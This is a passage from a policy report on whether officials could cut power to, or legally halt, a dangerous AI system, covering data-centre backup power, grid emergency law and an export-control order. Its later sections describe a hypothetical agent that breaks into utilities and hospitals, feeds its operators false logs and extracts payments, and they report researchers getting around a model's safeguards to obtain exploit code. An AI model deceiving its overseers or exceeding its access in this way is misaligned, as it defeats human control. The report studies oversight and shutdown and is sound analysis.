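| 20 MW (a fifth of a 100 MW facility) | 5,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| 100 MW (a whole facility) | 25,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 140 MW (a facility with 100 MW of IT load) | 35,000 | 420,000 | 1,680,000 |

The Uptime Institute's design standard requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, but certification is voluntary. Some operators store much more. An operator can also make its fuel last longer by switching off servers. A 12-hour supply would last nearly 24 hours at half load if the operator also shut down half the engines and ran the rest efficiently.

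Once a site has used up its stored fuel, it depends on deliveries. A large road tanker carries about 30,000 litres, so 1.2 million litres is 40 loads. A 100 MW site would need a tanker every 72 minutes to keep running at full load. Operators commonly contract with fuel suppliers for priority deliveries in an emergency. These contracts are most reliable when one site has lost its substation and the surrounding roads and depots are working normally. In a regional blackout, a supplier might have promised priority to several data centres, hospitals would want the same diesel, and the depot might need a generator to pump it.

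When engines run for days, technicians also have to change the oil and filters. Diesel stored for years can contain water or sludge that blocks the filters, and a one-hour monthly test may not reveal this. The best evidence would be a long test at the site's full load, with refuelling while the engines run.

### Why a training site may back up less

A bank's data centre normally has generators for its whole load, because an interruption would cost the bank far more than the generators do. Generators can be harder to justify for AI training, because in a power failure the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to restart thousands of machines. A run that saves a checkpoint every half hour loses at most half an hour of work. Generators for several hundred megawatts are expensive, take time to obtain, need air permits and would sit idle almost all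 the time.

Consulting-Specifying Engineer (2026), a trade publication, recommends "selective generator coverage" for AI sites. Generators and batteries would protect the chips, the core of the network and the cooling system, and keep the site stable long enough for its work to shut down safely. They would not be meant to keep every job running indefinitely. This is design advice and doesn't show how many sites have followed it, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's finding from permits that the largest AI sites increasingly have too few generators to power the whole site.

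Suppose a 100 MW training campus had generators for 20 MW. When the grid failed, its batteries would give the operator a few minutes to save a checkpoint and stop most of the chips. The generators would then power the cooling pumps, the storage that held the checkpoint, the network and the control room. Running the generators for two days would take only 240,000 litres of diesel. But 20 MW is enough for about 6,800 B200 chips with their cooling and other overheads. If the operator used most of that power for computing instead, the site could run many copies of a trained model.

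A site that serves users has more reason to back up everything, unless the company can move their requests elsewhere. An official who knows only that a site is an AI data centre can't safely infer how much of it has backup power, and would have to ask which halls and equipment the generators supply.

### When many sites switch at once

The best evidence that backup systems work on a large scale comes from Northern Virginia, where dozens of data centres have disconnected from the grid together at least three times in about two years. The surrounding grid kept working each time.

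NERC's review confirms that about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, disappeared on 10 July 2024. At about 7 p.m. a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic controls disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, because some faults, such as a branch touching the wire, are temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip. Voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds at a time.

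Most of the demand that stayed off, about 1,260 MW, left the grid 16 seconds after the first dip, when a third dip brought the counting controls to their limit. These sites did not return for hours. No utility equipment had disconnected them, and the line's protection had worked correctly throughout. The problem was that nobody had coordinated two sensible arrangements. Utilities try to reconnect a line several times because many faults clear by themselves, and data centres disconnect after several dips because repeated dips can damage equipment or drain the batteries.

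The grid absorbed the loss of 1,500 MW of demand without serious trouble. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage reached 107 per cent of normal before operators brought it down. NERC was more concerned about the effects of larger losses in future, and about sites reconnecting all at once, which would force power stations to increase their output just as quickly.

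The number of data centres involved is less certain than the megawatts lost. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives 60. A Wall Street Journal report that Christie reproduces in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* gives about 70. The same report describes a second event in February 2025, when a high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 data centres switched to backup together. PJM dates it to 17 February and again puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW. A PJM executive told the Journal he was worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW dropped off the grid simultaneously.

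At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand made the grid voltage rise sharply, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to leave the grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in its history. The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Some sites may have reconnected between the two losses, which would explain the difference.

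PJM brought supply and demand back within its normal limits in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks the data centres' settings are too sensitive and the sites should have stayed connected. The second wave of disconnections supports his view, because a single grid fault caused the first group to disconnect, and that in turn caused others to disconnect.

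It is less clear how long the sites stayed on backup in July 2026. A Dominion spokesperson called it "a very short period of time", according to Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. If so, most of these sites returned to the grid much faster than those in 2024. But Dominion was defending itself against the suggestion that it had disconnected its customers, so it had no particular reason to be precise.

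*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia, cites NERC's finding that data centres caused two losses of demand above 1,000 MW in 2025 alone, and many more above 100 MW. Savalia argues that each site's settings were reasonable on their own, because a site that switches to its battery unnecessarily loses almost nothing, while one that waits too long may lose its servers. But developers copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites now tend to disconnect from the grid together. NERC and PJM each filed proposals for new requirements in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), but PJM does not expect NERC's minimum rules for staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

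*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system, treats on-site backup as one of the main obstacles to a fast shutdown. It cites two recent events in which backup kept data centres running without the grid. The three Virginia events show that thousands of megawatts can move to backup in moments without anyone giving an order. They are weaker evidence of how long backup can last, because the longest event lasted only hours. Judging how reliable the equipment was would also require a count of generators that failed to start, which NERC did not publish.

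### Sites that make their own power

A grid failure may barely affect a data centre with its own gas plant, provided the plant can disconnect from the grid and match its output to the site's demand on its own. Matching demand is difficult when thousands of chips start and stop together, so such sites usually need batteries to absorb the swings.

Announcements greatly overstate how much of this generation exists. The often-quoted count of 46 data centres with 56 gigawatts comes from *Bypassing the Grid*, published in early 2026 by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. It covers data centres that planned to generate their own power, equal to about 30 per cent of all planned US data-centre capacity. Developers had announced about 90 per cent of these projects in 2025. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* later described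 the 46 sites as "using" this approach, which made planned generation sound operational.

According to Cleanview (2026), the total had reached roughly 90 gigawatts by the middle of the year, of which about 2 gigawatts, or 2.2 per cent, were operating. Another 1.2 per cent was under construction, 36 per cent had permits, and the remaining 60 per cent had only been announced or was in early planning. Four projects were operating, and xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis accounted for 1,498 MW, about three-quarters of the operating capacity.

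On 21 October, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. This implies a little under 4 gigawatts in operation and perhaps 4 more being built. Cleanview had expected only 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. It also found that Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers of on-site gas power.

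Forecasts for 2027 depend on how many projects finish on time. In June, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecast 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The upper figure assumes that every project with a signed tenant meets its schedule. Fermi America couldn't raise the money for its Project Matador without a tenant, and satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months, although the company's website described the project as under construction. Equipment orders are a better sign of intent than announcements, and SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of binding orders for AI sites, but a turbine also needs a permit and a gas supply before it can run a data centre.

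Most of these projects will probably keep or later obtain a grid connection. The risk-analysis firm Occam Edge counts only 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with 10.6 gigawatts announced, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Vantage Data Centers already runs a site in Virginia this way. The utility could not connect it for years, so in September 2025 Vantage began running it entirely on eight gas turbines brought in by truck.

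Unlike diesel generators, gas plants need a working pipeline almost continuously, because very few sites could store enough gas to run one for long. At 35 per cent efficiency, generating 100 MW for 48 hours takes about 1.3 million cubic metres of gas at ordinary pressure, roughly a thousand times the volume of the equivalent diesel. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 gigawatt campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI, and Axios reports that this could contribute to a years-long delay.

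Turbines also break down. Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts* considers a site with 41 turbines, each out of action with faults 3 to 5 per cent of the time. On average one or two would be down at any moment, even before planned maintenance. A careful operator allows for this with spare turbines, but a fault in a shared control system or gas line can stop them all. Even a site with no grid connection can have a second source of power. Axios reported that a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators instead. If that site had a load of 10 MW, it would have burned about 60,000 litres of diesel.

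### What officials can find out about backup

Air permits are the best public source of information on backup generators, and Cleanview also uses the permits to identify and locate individual gas turbines. If the generators' total capacity is less than the site's expected demand, the site probably has only partial backup, but the permit may not show which halls the generators serve.

Permits are less useful for working out how long the generators could run. They may limit annual operating hours, but mainly to control pollution from testing and routine use. Federal air rules don't limit how long emergency engines can run in an emergency. The federal government can call on backup generators to support the grid. It did so in October, when it estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup capacity of all kinds, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers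 ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

Local fire departments may have better information about fuel than the energy authorities. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 generally requires a site with at least 10,000 pounds of diesel, about 5,400 litres, to report its supply every year to state and local emergency planners and to the fire department. At full load, a 100 MW data centre would burn that much in 13 minutes, so any large site with diesel backup should exceed the threshold. The report gives the maximum and average daily amounts stored during the previous year. If a 100 MW site reported a maximum of 600,000 litres, an official could calculate that full tanks would last about 24 hours.

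The Environmental Protection Agency's oil-spill rules provide a second check. They require many sites with more than 1,320 gallons (about 5,000 litres) of above-ground oil storage to keep a plan listing each tank's capacity. Operators normally keep the plan on site for inspectors instead of sending it to the agency. Both sets of rules exist to prevent fires and pollution, so an energy or security official might not think to consult them. Neither would show how much fuel was in the tanks at a given time.

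Grid authorities are learning more about what data centres do in the first seconds of a grid disturbance than about how they keep running in the hours that follow. In its May alert, NERC urges planners to collect the settings that determine when a site disconnects from the grid and when it reconnects. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells planners who are unsure of a site's settings to assume that it will disconnect if voltage falls below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will not reconnect during the simulation. Savalia argues that this gives data-centre owners a reason to disclose their real settings if their equipment performs better than the assumption. They have no similar incentive to disclose their fuel stocks, which do not affect the simulation.

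EIA's surveys may add questions about the type of backup and its fuel, but an annual answer of "diesel" would not distinguish a site with six hours of fuel from one with four days' worth. To estimate how long a site could run on backup, an official would need the current fuel level, the load on the generators, the results of the last full-load test and the terms of the refuelling contract. The operator has all this information and could give it over the phone, but may not know how many other sites its fuel supplier has promised to serve first. An emergency planner could find that out only by asking the supplier or comparing the contracts of every large site in the area.

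## Who can cut or ration a data centre's electricity?

A US grid operator can have a data centre disconnected within minutes when electricity runs short, but no official has a clear power under US energy law to disconnect one when supplies are ample and the danger comes from what the machines are computing. Congress and the states wrote these laws to keep electricity flowing, and nearly all the powers in them apply only when the grid itself is in trouble.

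### Who sheds load in a grid emergency

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the rest of the system keeps running. In the United States, operators in grid control rooms make that decision, not a government department. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* summarises the chain of command in EOP-011-4, NERC's mandatory standard for emergencies. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal in its area. A reliability coordinator ranks above it and has the highest authority over the grid's operation. PJM and ERCOT each do both jobs in their regions.

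Only a reliability coordinator can declare an Energy Emergency Alert, which has three levels. At level 1, the operator is using or has committed all its supply. At level 2, it calls on customers to reduce demand. At level 3, it is cutting off firm customers (those who have not agreed to interruptions) or is about to. The coordinator can skip levels if the situation is severe enough. But a balancing authority that is short of energy must use every available generator and every demand-reduction agreement before it asks for level 3.

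The operator then tells transmission companies and utilities how many megawatts to drop, and they open the breakers. Utilities usually rotate the outages among local circuits and try to spare those that supply hospitals and emergency call centres. A large data centre often has its own high-voltage line instead of sharing a local circuit, so a rotation could miss it unless the utility's plan includes it. A data centre that is paid to cut its demand through a demand-response programme agrees to lose power before its neighbours.

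If the grid's frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect customers in a fraction of a second, while load shedding ordered by a control room takes minutes. At the worst point of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, Texas utilities had cut off about 20,000 MW of demand. The storm killed more than 200 people, which helps explain why officials now want data centres to come off the grid before homes do.

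### The Energy Secretary's emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal government its main emergency power over electricity. The U.S. Code still names "the Commission", but Congress has transferred the power to the Energy Secretary. The Secretary can use it during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a jump in demand, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of equipment, fuel or water for generating it, or "other causes". The Secretary can act without notice or a hearing.

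The Secretary can then order "temporary connections of facilities and such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as the Secretary judges best for the emergency and the public interest. The section sets no general time limit, but an order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The shortest order the Congressional Research Service found ran for four hours on each of two days during a Texas heatwave in September 2023.

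The department's rules are narrower than the statute. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity* (1981) defines an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". It applies the power to an "entity" that owns or operates equipment for generating or carrying electricity, and describes a corporate entity as a "utility". Utilities, state commissions and governors can all apply for an order. An applicant has to supply 30 days of load data and show that it can't serve its firm customers without more power. A governor who wanted to stop a computation when supply was ample could not truthfully complete that application, but the department can also act without one.

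### The orders on backup generators

In January 2026 the department used section 202(c) on data centres. On 22 January, before Winter Storm Fern, Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators asking them to be ready to use customers' backup generators. ERCOT applied two days later, in its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026), and Wright signed the order that evening.

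The order let ERCOT direct generators and batteries at data centres and other large sites to run "as a last resort", just before or during a level 3 alert. It exempted backup equipment serving critical needs at places such as hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres and waterworks. It lasted until the end of 27 January. An amended version allowed ERCOT to call on the generators even if running them would break the limits in their federal environmental permits, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT told the market on 25 January that the order did not cover customers already enrolled in its paid emergency programme.

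The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation* (2026) confirms similar orders on 26 January for PJM, until 31 January, and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas, until 30 January. In *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, Wittenberg (2026) called the approach novel and reported that it put reliability ahead of air-pollution rules. The orders allowed grid operators to call on the generators, but do not show that any data centre switched to diesel.

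On 17 May, PJM asked for another order because it had forecast less than 5,800 MW of spare capacity in unusually hot weather. It wanted authority to make data centres run on their own generators "rather than grid power". The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) granted the request the next day and was in force until 20 May. PJM could pass its instructions through the local utilities.

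The department can therefore act within a day when a grid operator asks. But these orders would not stop an AI system, because they are meant to move a data centre off the grid while its computers keep running. They also cover only the backup equipment a site has. At the hypothetical 100 MW training campus with generators for only 20 MW, the order would let PJM have the generators switched on but would not clearly let it cut off the other 80 MW. PJM would need its ordinary load-shedding authority for that.

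The orders do set one useful precedent for an official who wanted to go further. The department treated a generator on a customer's site as "generation" under section 202(c) and directed its owner to comply, although its 1981 rules appear to be written for utilities. The department granted a request for rehearing of the Texas order on 4 February, after the order had expired, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

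### Grid security emergencies

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. It applies only after the President has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing. The U.S. Code defines this as a physical attack on critical electric infrastructure, a geomagnetic storm, an electromagnetic pulse, or "a malicious act using electronic communication". The event must also significantly harm the grid's reliability or pose an imminent danger of doing so. An attack that harmed only hospitals or banks would not qualify.

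Critical electric infrastructure means the parts of the high-voltage system whose loss would damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The section also protects the electricity infrastructure that serves designated defence facilities.

Once the President has acted, the Secretary can issue "such orders for emergency measures as are necessary" to protect or restore reliability. This power is broader than section 202(c), which limits the Secretary to ordering listed actions, such as connecting facilities and generating or delivering electricity. It also covers more parties, because the orders can bind NERC, its regional bodies, and "any owner, user, or operator" of the infrastructure. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the President must make a new written finding each time the Secretary renews it.

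A data centre that draws power from critical high-voltage lines is, in ordinary language, a user of them. FERC has moved towards the same view under Section 215, a related part of the law that applies reliability standards to "users" of the bulk-power system. The National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) reports that FERC's July order on computational loads may be its first attempt to apply that word to a class of electricity consumers. The argument is weaker for a small site on a local distribution line, and fails for an off-grid campus.

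The procedure does not have to be slow. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) calls for at least one meeting of an emergency council inside the department, followed by recommendations to the Secretary. The department should also consult the industry, other agencies, Canada and Mexico if there is time. The Secretary can choose a different procedure if the emergency requires it. But no Secretary appears to have used the power, so nobody knows how long the President's lawyers would take to agree that an event met the definition.

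### State regulators and governors

The Federal Power Act leaves the regulation of most retail electricity sales and local distribution to the states rather than FERC, and a data centre that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer. In 2026 FERC rejected PJM's proposed rules for curtailing large customers, saying the matter belonged to the states. PJM can still shed load in an emergency, but a permanent rule requiring large data centres to give up power before other customers would need the agreement of regulators throughout PJM's territory, or new federal law.

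State utility commissions approve the terms on which a utility serves its customers. A utility generally has a duty to supply anyone in its territory who pays and follows the rules, so it needs a recognised reason to disconnect a customer. The usual reason is non-payment, which requires notice. Texas rules also let a utility disconnect a customer without notice when there is "a known dangerous condition". A regulator would normally take that to mean a hazard such as exposed wiring or a damaged transformer. A lawyer could argue that it also covers a computer attacking hospitals, but that reading is untested in court.

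Governors have broader emergency powers, but these vary from state to state. Virginia's emergency law, for example, lets the governor restrict and allocate fuel, goods, services and other resources, which could plausibly include a data centre's electricity. Such laws don't depend on the condition of the grid, and they may bind the data centre's operator as well as its utility.

Texas has gone furthest in writing specific rules for data centres. Its Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, sets a default threshold of 75 MW for a large load, according to Compute Law Blog's *Texas retail power and PUCT rules for AI data centers*. A 75 MW site could hold about 26,000 Nvidia B200 chips if that figure is the load of the whole facility. New sites above the threshold must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand when firm customers are losing power.

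The version of the bill that a committee of the Texas Legislature considered also requires a large customer to tell its utility about its on-site backup generation, and the utility to pass the information to ERCOT. This covers only generation that can't export to the grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand, so the 20 MW of generators at the 100 MW training campus wouldn't count. ERCOT would therefore learn about sites that could disconnect from the grid and keep running, but not necessarily about sites where most of the computing would stop.

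In July 2026, the Texas utility commission ruled that a planned data centre must be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, if necessary by physically opening a breaker, Utility Dive reports. The data centre can't earn money from demand-response programmes for doing so. It would be built beside a power plant that already had one data centre, and the two would together need about 525 MW, nearly twice the plant's 265.5 MW. The developer argued that the new site should therefore be exempt from the curtailment duties that applied to the existing one, but the commission rejected this argument.

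That order gives Texas much of the equipment and the procedure that an official would need to disconnect a dangerous AI system. But the duty to disconnect applies only once there is a grid emergency, and ERCOT could not lawfully declare one just because it had the equipment to disconnect a data centre.

In August 2026, Governor Abbott paused grid approvals for data centres until ERCOT had finished its audit. Such a pause is a strong threat to a developer who has bought land and ordered chips, but it has no direct effect on a data centre that is already connected and running.

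### Britain's electricity emergency code

Britain has a similar chain of command for sudden grid emergencies. The National Energy System Operator, which balances the British grid, instructs local network companies to reduce demand, and automatic relays cut supply if frequency falls too quickly. On 9 August 2019, after lightning and the loss of several generators, those relays disconnected about a million customers in England and Wales without needing government approval.

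The government has an Electricity Supply Emergency Code for longer shortages. Ministers would first ask the public to use less electricity and might then restrict industrial and commercial use. If that wasn't enough, network companies would cut customers off by rota for three hours at a time. The Code divides customers into 18 blocks, and as the shortage worsened, more blocks would lose power at once. Most customers would know their turn in advance.

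Operators of essential sites can apply for protection from the rota. The network company can protect a site only if it can keep that site connected while disconnecting the area around it. A large data centre with its own supply line would meet this condition more easily than one in an ordinary business park. Its operator would still have to show that its services were essential, because the sector's designation as critical national infrastructure in 2024 did not exempt every data centre. That would be much harder to show for training a model than for running hospital records.

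Two Acts give the Code its legal force. In an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, the Energy Act 1976 allows the government to obtain exceptional powers through an Order in Council, which the monarch makes on ministers' advice. Ministers can then regulate or prohibit the production, supply and use of electricity. Parliament must later approve the Order for it to continue.

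The British power covers the use of electricity, whereas section 202(c) in the US deals with producing and moving it, so a lawyer has to stretch the section to cover a customer's consumption. A British minister could forbid a class of customers to use any electricity, including, on a plain reading, electricity from their own generators. Britain used similar controls in early 1974, when a miners' dispute reduced coal supplies and the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week.

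Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets the Secretary of State direct a licensed electricity company, after consulting it, to do or not do a particular thing to mitigate a civil emergency. The minister could therefore order a network company to open a named breaker. But the Act defines a civil emergency as an emergency that the minister thinks is likely to disrupt electricity supplies, so an AI system that threatened only banks would not meet the test.

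| Power | When it applies | Who decides | Who must comply | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency load shedding | Supply is short or the grid unstable | Reliability coordinator | Grid companies and utilities | Until the grid recovers |
| Section 202(c) | War, or an electricity emergency | Energy Secretary | Utilities and, in the 2026 orders, owners of backup generators | 90 days, renewable, if the order may conflict with environmental law |
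| Section 215A | An attack or solar storm that threatens grid reliability | President, then Energy Secretary | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure | 15 days, renewable |
| Texas large-load law | Grid emergency | ERCOT, through utilities | Customers of 75 MW or more | Until the emergency ends |
| Energy Act 1976 (Britain) | Actual or threatened fuel or electricity emergency | Government, subject to Parliament | Suppliers and users of electricity | Depends on Parliament's approval |
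| Electricity Act 1989, section 96 (Britain) | Emergency likely to disrupt electricity supplies | Secretary of State | Licensed electricity companies | None fixed |

### Could an official use these powers to stop a computation?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an out-of-control AI system fast enough, and that the realistic route would be through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that US electricity law was not written with the idea that an activity inside one building could endanger people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response.

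The wording of section 202(c) supports them. The causes of emergency it lists concern the supply of electricity or the demand for it. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "or other causes", as covering things similar to those before it. The actions the Secretary can order are ways of providing electricity, and disconnecting a customer is not among them. In its rules, the department also says it expects to use this authority to meet "a specific inadequate power supply situation". It would be very hard to apply the section to an AI system that was breaking into hospital networks while there was plenty of spare generation.

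The government could reply that "other causes" should be read literally, and that Congress left the Secretary to judge both the emergency and the public interest. It could also argue that a power to direct the "delivery" of electricity includes a power to decide who doesn't receive it. The backup-generator orders support this second argument a little, because they took electricity away from some customers so that others could have it, but they did so in a real or expected shortage. Judges have also had less reason to accept the department's reading since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. The section's wartime power doesn't require a shortage, but the government would still have to show that the United States was engaged in a war and that cutting off a customer was one of the permitted actions.

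The case for section 215A is much stronger if the AI system threatens the grid. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented machines in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and feeds the firm false logs.

If the agent had reached the control systems of a large utility, the President could reasonably find an imminent danger to critical electric infrastructure. The Secretary could then order the utility to disconnect the data centre, or possibly order the data centre's owner to switch off the hall where the agent was running. An order limited to that hall would be easier to defend as "necessary" than one that cut off every tenant.

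A court would still have to decide whether a program can commit a "malicious act". It could find that malice requires a human with a bad intention, and the firm in this example doesn't know what its agent is doing. Or it could find that Congress was describing a kind of attack, whoever or whatever carried it out. The second reading fits the section's purpose better, because a grid operator needs the same protection whether the attacker is a person or a program. Colgan and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong for an agent that was inside a utility's control systems. It is much more convincing for one that had reached only the hospitals.

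A transmission operator may order a data centre off the grid if sudden changes in its demand threaten reliability. An order given for that reason would be lawful even if it also stopped a dangerous computation. Officials might be tempted to invent a grid problem to stop one, but an order based on that excuse would be open to legal challenge. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was contrived.

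The utility might have to decide whether to obey long before a judge ruled on any of this. Section 202(c) protects a company that complies from liability under environmental law. Section 215A adds protection for breaches of the Federal Power Act and of reliability standards, unless the company was grossly negligent. Neither clearly protects the utility if other tenants of the data centre sue for their losses under a contract. A utility that received an unusual order would therefore have good reason to consult its lawyers before cutting the power.

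## Who can order an operator to stop computing?

Officials can use energy law to stop a data centre only when the grid is in trouble. Other laws apply to the company that runs the computers, the building or its network connections, and some can be used quickly. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours. But no federal statute clearly lets an official order a data centre in the US to stop computing, so a forced shutdown would normally need a judge. Australia already has a fairly explicit power to give such an order, and Britain could create one by emergency regulation.

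### Court orders

A judge can stop a computation only if somebody brings a recognised legal claim, and it isn't enough that the computation looks dangerous. The Justice Department can ask a federal court to halt a continuing fraud, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victims of a break-in sue for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Getting the order can take a few hours once the papers are ready, but gathering the evidence usually takes much longer.

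US courts have already issued orders to stop networks of hijacked computers. Microsoft sued the unknown operators of the Rustock network in February 2011. About five weeks later, under a court order, US marshals helped it seize servers from hosting companies' working data centres in seven American cities. That April the Justice Department won a restraining order against the Coreflood network, which let it replace the criminals' server with its own and send infected machines a command to stop running the program. The owners of those machines had done nothing wrong.

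Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that would give a court more grounds to act than most dangerous AI systems would, because it also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The developer of the underlying model licensed it to the firm that modified it, and could not stop the agent because it controls neither the agent nor the machines. The order would have to go to that firm or to the owner of the colocation site. The firm might contest the order in good faith if the agent's false logs had misled it.

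An injunction binds the parties to a case and anyone acting together with them, so to bind the landlord as well, the government could name it as a defendant or use the All Writs Act of 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under that Act making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Act's limits are unsettled. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, and Apple resisted until the FBI got into the phone another way six weeks later.

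A search warrant can be quicker, because a judge can approve one by telephone. Agents can then seize computers used in a crime. In April 2009, FBI agents investigating a telephone fraud took servers from Core IP Networks, a colocation company in Dallas. Its chief executive said nearly 50 businesses had lost access to their email and data.

The main legal doubt is whether anybody has broken the law. Fraud and computer-crime statutes generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the misled firm did neither. A judge might assume that somebody was committing a crime if hospitals were losing control of their systems. It would be much harder to get an order to stop a training run that had alarmed its developers but not yet harmed anyone.

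Federal cyber security officials could not act without the court. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can tell civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product, but it has no similar power over private companies. In January 2024 it gave those agencies about two days to disconnect remote-access equipment made by Ivanti.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule normally needs (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier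 AI*).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

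According to War on the Rocks, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and the government sent its letter after a 24-hour scramble. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation. He also said that such letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that approval makes the letters faster to issue but removes a check against mistakes.

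Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access to Fable 5 stopped for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's models not covered by the order stayed available.

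David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the result of Amazon's technique to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow, and later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

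The order ended through negotiation rather than a court ruling. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, almost 19 days after the letter that imposed the order.

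Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's final letter, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes via Reuters. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

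### Was the order lawful?

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreigners from every country. Just Security notes that the government has long sent such letters, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

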